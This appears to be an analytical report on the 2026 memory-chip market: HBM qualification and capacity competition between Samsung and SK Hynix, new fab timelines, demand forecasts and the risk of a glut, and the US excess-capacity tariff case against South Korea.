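The next round of approvals is under way. Both companies sent customers HBM4E samples in the second quarter. Samsung plans to start mass production in the first half of 2027 and increase it in the second half. SK Hynix says qualification of its chips is on the customers' schedule.

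SK Hynix is also working with major customers on custom HBM, which it designs around a particular AI chip, as 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행*. Custom designs would probably make each approval more important, since a customer that has built its chip around one maker's stack can't easily switch to another's.

### HBM or ordinary DRAM

While approval was pending, SK Hynix moved some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM for servers and low-power devices, according to TrendForce. The move was very profitable. The company's shipments of DDR5, the current type of server memory, rose by more than 40% in the third quarter.

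According to TrendForce, SK Hynix's total DRAM revenue rose 43% to $55.3 billion. The increase of about $17 billion was more than twice Bernstein's estimate of the company's entire HBM revenue. In the quarter when SK Hynix may have lost the HBM lead, its share of the whole DRAM market rose by almost four percentage points and its operating margin was 80%, a figure Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

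A company's HBM share is therefore a poor guide to how well its memory business is doing. Based on the Bernstein and TrendForce figures combined, HBM brought in only about 14% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue and 12% of Samsung's. The share figures also don't show whether customers turned a company away or it found a better use for its wafers, and both seem to have been true of SK Hynix.

Memory makers choose between HBM and ordinary DRAM by what each wafer can earn. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit, it has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for more than that to cover the cost of stacking. If the price of ordinary DRAM then rises 30%, HBM has to sell for 3.9 times ordinary DRAM's original price to match it, before stacking costs. But makers and customers settle HBM terms about a year ahead, as Samsung and SK Hynix have both done for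 2027, while contract prices for ordinary DRAM change every quarter, so HBM revenue per wafer falls behind in a rising market.

That seems to have happened in 2026. SK Hynix's finance chief said the terms for 2027 reflect the higher value of HBM4 and will narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM. Since a higher HBM price narrows the gap, ordinary DRAM must be more profitable now.

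Memory makers still have good reasons to keep making HBM. The fixed terms that look poor in a boom protect them if ordinary DRAM prices fall. A company that skipped a generation would also lose experience it needs for the next one, and its stacking machines would stand idle. AI servers need both kinds of memory, so customers can't use unlimited HBM without more DDR5.

The market also partly corrects itself. In October 2025 SK Hynix said that memory makers' preference for HBM was limiting the supply of ordinary chips. The shortage raised the price of those chips, so manufacturers moved some wafers back to making them. This correction takes months because HBM uses its own die designs, and manufacturers can't switch a wafer from one product to the other halfway through production.

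### Which fabs can matter, and when

New cleanrooms would ease this choice, because a company with more wafers can make more HBM without cutting DDR5 output. The table sorts the sites by when they can start to affect HBM sales. Some fabs appear later than their opening dates would suggest, because it takes time to go from opening a cleanroom to selling finished stacks.

| Period | Samsung | SK Hynix |
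|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2027 | 1c line at P4 | M15X |
| 2028 | P5 Fab 1, Onyang Line 5 | First cleanrooms at Y1, P&T7 |
| 2029 | More of P5 | More of Y1, packaging in Indiana |
| From 2030 | Gwangju, perhaps the Yongin national complex | Y2, Gwangju |

SK Hynix opened M15X and brought in its first machines by October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*, about 14 months before the fab is due to reach full capacity. At the same pace, Y1's first cleanroom would reach full capacity in April 2028. Y1's first production wafers are due only in late 2027, and stacking and testing come after that, so Y1 will add very little to HBM sales that year even if it opens on time.

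The 2027 volumes are already agreed, so each company's share that year will depend mostly on whether it can deliver. That depends on yields and on the new capacity at Samsung's P4 and SK Hynix's M15X. The size of the P4 line isn't public, so it is hard to tell which company will add more capacity.

The new fabs should begin to affect the HBM race in 2028. Y2 is in the last row because, if it is built at Y1's pace, it won't produce wafers until early 2030. M17 is not in the table because it will make NAND.

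Each wafer will also yield fewer chips in later HBM generations. Samsung said in October that HBM4E and HBM5 need larger dies and more steps for metal wiring. A fab that opens in 2029 could fill every cleanroom on schedule and still make fewer stacks than if it made HBM4.

Some of the limits lie outside the memory fabs. An eight-layer stack uses a third fewer DRAM dies than a twelve-layer one, so the same number of DRAM dies makes 50% more stacks, but each stack needs its own base die. SK Hynix said it had already allowed for the extra base dies and packaging work, as 권 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배*.

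Samsung may find this harder because it expects demand for its contract chipmaking at 8 nanometres and finer, a range that includes the 4-nanometre process it uses for base dies, to exceed capacity next year. It will presumably give its own HBM priority, but every base die it makes uses capacity it might have sold to an outside customer, and more DRAM fabs won't solve that.

(Customers don't lose a third of the memory in each stack, because SK Hynix expects the change to come with HBM4E, whose dies hold more. If each die held a third more, for instance, an eight-layer stack would have 89% of the capacity of a twelve-layer HBM4 stack.)

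### Fabs against yield and approval

The last two years suggest fairly clearly that production capacity alone does not decide the lead. In early 2025 Samsung had plenty of DRAM capacity but trouble supplying HBM, and it lost first place in the overall DRAM market to SK Hynix. It regained first place at the end of the year, after major AI customers had accepted its HBM, and by mid-2026 had held it for three quarters in a row, according to Shaik's *Samsung remains world's biggest DRAM maker with 39% market share* (2026).

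In 2026, SK Hynix was the one that fell behind. It lost share while it waited for approval, even though it had opened M15X ahead of schedule, largely to make HBM. Both times, the company that fell behind had wafers it could have used but lacked a product that customers would accept in volume.

Output will probably decide market share from now on, since both companies have HBM4 in volume production. SK Hynix says customers are asking for more than twice the HBM it can supply, and in a shortage that severe, an approved maker can sell everything it produces. But output in 2027 depends on the companies' existing wafer capacity and how much of it they use for HBM.

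Samsung has the larger DRAM business, with 38% of DRAM revenue to SK Hynix's 29%. If both gave HBM the same share of their business, Samsung would sell about 1.3 times as much, though revenue is only a rough stand-in for wafers, particularly after SK Hynix's recent price rises. SK Hynix has stayed ahead in HBM by giving it a larger share of its output, which costs the company profit when ordinary DRAM earns more. SK Hynix therefore needs new cleanrooms more urgently, and a long delay at Y1 would hurt its position in HBM more than a similar delay at P5 would hurt Samsung's.

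Yield should also matter less as HBM4 matures. Raising yield from 60% to 80% gave Samsung a third more product, but raising it from 80% to 90% would add only an eighth. By 2028, if both companies have similar yields and approval for HBM4E, floor space could well decide which sells more. A failed qualification would still matter more than floor space. A company that missed most of a year with a new generation, as SK Hynix did with HBM4, could not make up the loss with one extra cleanroom.

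DIGITIMES's *Global top-3 memory maker status, 3Q 2026* (2026) found that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were all concentrating their expansion on DRAM fabs and HBM packaging. When every maker expands at about the same time, customers get more memory, but the effects on market share partly offset each other, so shares may not change much.

Samsung and SK Hynix have both pledged to build fabs in Gwangju, in the southwest, with a target of June 2030 for the first chips. By then, HBM4E will be about three years old and customers will be approving a later generation. The fabs could still change which company leads in HBM if one built there and the other decided to wait.

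## Demand forecasts and the dispute over excess capacity

A chipmaker that decides to build a fab now is betting on memory prices around 2030. In late 2026, memory is scarce and prices are still rising, which encourages construction. But in November the US government proposed new tariffs on South Korea, partly because it expects the southwestern fabs to produce more chips than the world will need.

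### The shortage in late 2026

DRAM makers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter, 24.5% more than in the second, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). North American cloud companies had just finished negotiating multi-year supply agreements, and then ordered additional server memory. The shortage has also reached older kinds of DRAM, which the three largest makers have been phasing out to concentrate on newer ones. Nanya, a Taiwanese company that still makes the older kinds, increased its revenue by 60% in the quarter.

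Prices have been climbing for well over a year. DRAM contract prices in the third quarter of 2025 were already 170% higher than a year earlier, according to Koh (2026) in *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025*, written for the regional economic monitor AMRO.

TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. That is slower than in the third, because long-term agreements now cap the price of about half the memory that customers buy, and makers of PCs and phones can't afford much more. The strain on PC and phone makers is a warning sign, because demand for memory falls when phone makers fit less of it or sell fewer phones, just as it does when planned data centres aren't built.

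In July South Korea's central bank dismissed worries that the boom had peaked. It said that demand had surged while supply was growing slowly, and it expected the boom to last for some time, according to The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026). Memory prices have supported that view so far. But on 13 October the main South Korean share index fell by as much as 7.4%, on its fifth losing day in a row, as investors sold chip shares over doubts about how long the AI boom could last, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s stock rout raises doubts over durability of chip windfall* (2026). Memory prices were still rising at the time, so the sellers were presumably worried about later years, which are the ones that matter for a new fab.

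### Two forecasts and who made them

Song reported that SK Hynix cited the market research firm Omdia when it announced in August that it would build Y2 and M17. Omdia expects demand for DRAM and NAND each to grow by an average of 19% a year from 2025 to 2030. In June, SK Hynix had forecast that investment in AI data centres would rise from $466 billion in 2025 to $3,379 billion in 2030, or about 49% a year. The 2030 figure is nearly twice South Korea's annual GDP.

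SK Hynix has an interest in forecasting strong demand. It sells memory to data centres, it was justifying a plan to spend 1,100 trillion won, and customers who expect a long shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. Omdia doesn't make memory, but it sells research to the companies that do. SK Hynix also chose which forecast to quote, and was unlikely to pick a low one when it was about to build two fabs.

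The forecasts measure different things. SK Hynix expects dollar investment in AI data centres to rise more than sevenfold. Omdia's forecast of 19% annual growth, which would multiply demand by about 2.4 in five years, covers all memory, including the chips in phones and PCs. It is probably measured in bits, since revenue has lately grown by more than 19% in a single quarter.

The two forecasts would agree if AI data centres bought 22% of the world's memory bits in 2025, their purchases grew in line with their investment, and everyone else's stayed flat. Total demand would then grow 2.4-fold, as Omdia expects. The 22% is an assumption chosen to produce that result, but the calculation shows how much demand could depend on one kind of customer. If investment in AI data centres only tripled by 2030, total memory demand would grow by 44% on the same assumptions, or less than 8% a year.

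### Doubling capacity, in wafers or in bits

The government hopes to double South Korea's memory capacity in five years, or about 15% growth a year. It hasn't specified whether it is measuring capacity in wafers or bits, and the target is either too low or too high for Omdia's forecast depending on which it means.

If it means bits, and the rest of the industry grows at the same pace, supply would be 16% short of demand. If it means wafers, the result depends on how many more bits makers can get from each wafer as their processes improve. The growth rates in the first column below are assumptions.

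| Yearly growth in bits per wafer | Total bits after doubling the wafers | Compared with demand at 2.39 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 times | 16% short |
| 3.6% | 2.39 times | Balanced |
| 5% | 2.55 times | 7% too many |
| 10% | 3.22 times | 35% too many |

So doubling the number of wafers would more than meet Omdia's forecast if bits per wafer grew by more than 3.6% a year. That rate is modest by past standards, although SK Hynix's managers said in October that finer circuits no longer add bits as quickly as they did. NAND makers can also increase bits per wafer by adding layers of cells.

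HBM would reduce any surplus because it takes about three times as many wafers per bit. If its share of DRAM wafers rose from 20% to 40% over the period, that change alone would lower average bits per wafer by 15%. With process improvements of 5% a year, this would turn a 7% surplus into a shortage of about 9%. With improvements of 10% a year, the surplus would shrink from 35% to 14%.

These calculations assume that supply and demand start in balance, but demand currently exceeds supply, so the first new wafers would go to customers who are already waiting. The calculations also assume that the companies will fill their cleanrooms with machines, which they have been careful not to promise.

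The target also seems to cover only fabs in South Korea. Koh estimates that Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China account for 30% to 40% of each company's global output. If output in China stayed the same while output in South Korea doubled, the two companies' combined output would grow by only 60% to 70%.

On these figures, fairly ordinary assumptions can produce either a shortage or a glut in about 2031. The demand forecast adds more uncertainty than any of these assumptions. Doubling bit output would exactly match demand if demand grew by 15% a year instead of 19%, and few five-year forecasts of the memory market are accurate to within four percentage points.

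### How earlier booms ended

Memory makers have been through several cycles of boom and glut. Fabs take so long to build that those ordered during a boom tend to open together, sometimes after it has ended. Once the owner has paid for a fab and its machines, it makes sense to keep running them even when prices are poor, which prolongs the glut.

The last two booms ended when customers stopped buying. DRAM prices peaked in 2018 and then fell by more than half, because cloud companies had bought more than they needed and spent much of the following year using up their stock. The pandemic boom ended in 2022, when people who had bought computers for working at home didn't need another. SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023. Older gluts drove some companies into insolvency, including Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012.

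With fewer large makers left, each can more easily hold back supply when prices fall. But a shortage still makes orders hard to interpret. A customer that expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to order twice what it needs, or to order from two suppliers. SK Hynix says its customers want more than double the HBM it can supply, and some of that demand may disappear once supply improves. The cloud companies' extra orders this autumn could be for new servers or for stockpiles.

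South Korea as a whole is exposed to this risk. In June, Leif Eskesen, chief economist at the brokerage CLSA, advised the country to defend its lead in chips while reducing its dependence on the chip cycle (Lee, 2026, *How Korea can turn its chip boom into lasting strength*). The plan announced a week later does much more to defend that lead than to reduce that dependence.

### What rivals are adding

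The US chipmaker Micron, which has about a fifth of the DRAM market, said in June 2025 that it planned to invest about $200 billion in the United States, with two fabs in Idaho and up to four in New York. In China, CXMT already has 9% of DRAM revenue, and YMTC makes NAND. Both have state support and a large home market. US export controls restrict which chipmaking machines they can buy, so they are likely to add capacity for ordinary memory sooner than for the newest HBM.

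Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory. If they doubled their bit output by 2030, other makers would have to more than triple theirs to meet Omdia's forecast, which would leave Micron and the Chinese companies room to expand quickly. If the two instead doubled their wafer output and got 5% more bits from each wafer every year, the others could only double their bit output before the market was oversupplied.

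A glut would probably begin with ordinary DRAM and NAND, where the Chinese companies compete. It could then spread to HBM, since Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would all have a reason to move wafers there at the same time. M17 looks more exposed than Y2 because it will make only NAND, though its drives for AI data centres are at the high end of that market.

### Phased spending, contracts and cash

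Song says SK Hynix will respond to the cycle by spending the 1,100 trillion won in phases, taking account of market demand and its long-term supply contracts with customers. Phasing is its most useful safeguard because the company can stop buying machines at any time without anyone else's agreement.

A chipmaker that builds in phases still can't recover the cost of a shell, and phasing doesn't stop its rivals from adding capacity. If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all have empty cleanrooms when prices rise, each will be tempted to equip them before the others do. Because finished buildings let new supply arrive sooner, shortages should be shorter, but gluts could become more frequent.

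Supply contracts protect both sides, but not equally. The price caps that TrendForce describes protect customers from further increases, while chipmakers get more certain sales volumes. But SK Hynix's announced coverage is for 2027 and 2028, before Y2 opens, so that fab will depend on contracts that customers have yet to sign or extend. In a slump, a large customer can also ask for easier terms, and a supplier that wants the next order may well agree.

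The third safeguard is the companies' cash reserves. In November Edaily, which published Song's report, put Samsung and SK Hynix's combined reserves at more than 329 trillion won. That is nearly four times what SK Hynix's board has approved for Y1, Y2 and M17, so a bad year or two shouldn't stop construction. But it is only about a tenth of the cost of the two companies' domestic chip plans, and most of the rest has to come from future sales.

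Future sales could shrink quickly. SK Hynix's operating margin in the third quarter was 80%, so costs took up 20 of every 100 won in revenue. If prices halved while volumes and costs stayed the same, revenue would fall from 100 won to 50 and profit from 80 to 30. The company would still be extremely profitable by normal standards, but it would have less than half as much profit to invest in fabs.

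### The American finding of 25 November

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government impose tariffs on a country whose practices it finds unreasonable and a burden on American commerce. In March the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened investigations into 16 economies, alleging in its notice that trading partners had built "production capacity untethered from the incentives of domestic and global demand" (USTR 2026). On 25 November it announced findings against 14 economies (USTR 2026).

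South Korea was one of them, along with China, Japan and the European Union. The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026) reports that the agency cited South Korea's industrial plans and preferential loans from its state banks, and named cars, semiconductors and petrochemicals as the sectors of most concern. 박 reported that the agency gave the southwestern cluster as an example of state help for expanding capacity, pointing to simpler permits and new power and water supplies. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that such measures were "not responding to actual demand".

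The case against the chip industry also rests on several figures reported in *美, '과잉생산' 원인으로 韓 반도체·車 육성 정책 지목* (정, 2026). South Korea aims to export $200 billion of chips a year by 2030 and offers tax breaks to support that goal. Two Korean companies hold more than 70% of the DRAM market and 51% of the NAND market, which the agency attributes to government support. Manufacturing made up 28.3% of South Korea's GDP from 2021 to 2025, compared with 9.9% in the United States, while private consumption made up 48.5%, compared with 67.9%.

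Most of this is weak evidence of excess capacity in memory. The export target looks modest now, since Samsung and SK Hynix took in $128 billion from DRAM alone in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined share of DRAM revenue that quarter was about 67%, a little below the agency's figure, and a large market share doesn't show that a company makes too much. The agency's evidence is better for petrochemicals, where it found some South Korean plants running at only 60% to 70% of capacity. Memory makers have no comparable idle capacity and can't fill their orders.

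Part of the disagreement comes from how excess capacity is defined. In its March notice, USTR treated both unused plant and a large or persistent trade surplus as signs of it. South Korea's memory industry has no unused plant, but a shortage can make it appear to have more excess capacity, because higher prices increase the trade surplus even when the country exports the same number of chips.

The more serious argument is about a future glut. According to Faisal (2026), in *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*, an article on a small technology site, the agency's 194-page report on South Korea cites forecasts that memory prices will peak in 2027. The report also warns that CXMT and YMTC will add to a glut. Today's prices can't disprove this, because the southwestern fabs won't produce anything before 2030. But the agency is relying on a forecast, as SK Hynix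 is, and has its own interest in finding grounds for a tariff.

### Whether the state caused the expansion

In comments on the investigation, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, argued for a stricter test, in which tariffs against structural excess capacity need long-term evidence about a particular industry and a causal link to government actions (Lincicome, 2026). He also disputed the agency's benchmark that factories should run at 80% of capacity.

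The test's long-term view is sensible for memory chips, because one good or bad year is a poor guide to the next ten. The causal link is harder to establish. South Korea's government clearly influenced where the four fabs would go. Samsung made its interest in Gwangju depend on state help, and industry officials said both companies would rather have kept expanding at Yongin. If they would have built the same fabs at Yongin anyway, the help affected the fabs' location but not world supply.

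There is some evidence that the plan affected how much the companies build as well as where. Ministers argued that power and water near Seoul were running out, so the companies might have built less without a new site. Samsung also reportedly started its second P5 fab early at the government's request, and a 20% tax credit makes fabs cheaper in any location. These points give the American complaint some support, although the United States also pays companies to build fabs.

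### A tariff that leaves out chips

South Korean goods already face a tariff of up to 12.5%, which Washington announced in July after a separate investigation into forced labour. The proposed tariff would add up to 2.5 percentage points and bring the total to 15%, the ceiling the two countries agreed in 2025 in return for $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States. USTR warned that the tariff could rise to 25% if talks fail or South Korea doesn't keep its commitments.

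The chip fabs probably had little to do with the 15% tariff cap. The Trump administration opened its investigations into excess production because it needed a new legal basis for tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down its earlier ones in February. Japan, Taiwan, Switzerland and the EU would get the same cap, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026), though their industries differ a great deal. The fabs matter more to the threat of a 25% tariff. Avoiding it depends on easing American concerns about an oversupply of chips, according to Yi's *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026).

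Semiconductors are exempt, as are cars, steel and other goods covered by Section 232, a separate law under which the United States imposes tariffs on national security grounds (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*). The industries the agency criticised most would therefore largely escape, and the cost would fall on exporters of other goods, such as some plastics. If the rate rose to 25%, those exporters would have good reason to complain to their government about the fabs.

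Memory chips could still face US tariffs despite the exemption. South Korean memory chips have so far also been outside the Section 232 chip tariff, but the industry fears that Washington will widen it, according to Korea Economic Daily's *100% tariff on semiconductors if they aren’t made in the US*. A wider tariff would threaten them more directly than the excess capacity case. But much HBM would avoid a tariff on chips shipped directly from South Korea, because it goes to Taiwan first for assembly with AI processors.

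No new duty takes effect yet. USTR is accepting written comments until 5 January 2027 and will begin hearings on 25 January. South Korean officials and companies met on 1 December to check the agency's report for factual errors and prepare their comments, according to The Korea Herald's *Govt, industry discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity* (2026).

### Seoul's replies

South Korea's trade ministry rejected the allegation in a written submission in April, The Korea Times (2026) reported. At a hearing in Washington on 5 May, officials stressed that companies were restructuring weak industries voluntarily, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Attends USTR 'Section 301' Hearing, Emphasizes 'Market Principles'*.

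After the November finding, the ministry argued that companies' own investment plans drive the expansion and that the state only strengthens their abilities and builds infrastructure. It isn't considering major changes to industrial policy. Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan said keeping the 15% rate would be "more than a good result" (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). That was a realistic aim, since American officials had told him beforehand that they would respect the 2025 agreement.

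Three days later President Lee argued differently, saying that industrial competition had become a contest between nations and that "we're past the point where we can simply leave things to companies". He gave the southwestern cluster as an example. This defence of industrial policy is candid, but it is hard to reconcile with his ministry's claim that the market is in charge, and American officials could quote it at the January hearing.

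The president also said the problem is too little production, since chips are scarce and their prices are soaring. People in the chip industry agree. One told 박 that makers have to expand because memory is short, and that the United States supports fabs in Texas and Arizona. The same person thought an extra tariff on chips was unlikely because American technology companies would pay more. Another said plans for the southwest hadn't changed.

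The scarcity argument is right about 2026, but it would be stronger if the government also explained what it would do in a glut. The companies have said they would slow down, but the government may find a delay harder to accept because it has promised fabs to a particular region by June 2030.

### Pressure to build in America

Lee Jong-hwan, who teaches semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, thinks the American criticism is really meant to attract more chip factories. Events in 2026 support that view. In January, US officials threatened chipmakers with tariffs of up to 100% if they didn't build in the United States. The Korea Times (2026) reported that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called for US memory fabs in July, when neither Samsung nor SK Hynix planned to make advanced DRAM or NAND in the country. One industry source told the newspaper that Washington also wanted a share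 of the companies' profits.

The June plan may have made this worse. Lin (2026), in *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure*, warned within a week that committing 800 trillion won at home could lead the US to demand fabs there too. It is hard to claim a lack of money for fabs in Texas or New York after announcing the largest chip investment in South Korea's history.

Taiwan's trade deal gives an idea of what Washington might offer. Taiwanese companies that expand in the United States can import up to two and a half times their new American capacity without extra tariffs, according to Asia News Network's *When the chips are down*. The chip clause in South Korea's agreement is unclear, and US officials have said they will make separate arrangements with each country. The packaging plant in Indiana might earn SK Hynix little tariff relief under a rule like Taiwan's, because it will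 add no wafer capacity.

In early December, after a ground-breaking ceremony for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, President Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. He gave no rate for memory. A tariff that high would hurt American buyers during a shortage, so the threat is better understood as a bargaining position, but Samsung and SK Hynix can't ignore it while they decide where to build next.

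SK Hynix had been close to making the kind of US investment Washington wanted. Its American subsidiary Solidigm, which makes NAND storage, planned to spend about $45 billion (59 trillion won) on two plants in Marcy, New York. To help pay for them, SK Hynix wanted to expand its NAND factory in Dalian, China, with more American-made machines. That required US export licences, which Washington hasn't granted, and Solidigm has dropped the New York plan. SK Hynix had already put off listing Solidigm's shares in the United States in October, citing market volatility.

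Washington's effort to limit chipmaking in China therefore lost the United States two factories. An industry official quoted in the same article said the United States was pursuing both aims at once and squeezing Korean chipmakers between them. The cancellation also leaves M17 in Cheongju as SK Hynix's main new NAND project, so more of the company's expansion will now take place in South Korea. American trade officials are complaining about this shift.
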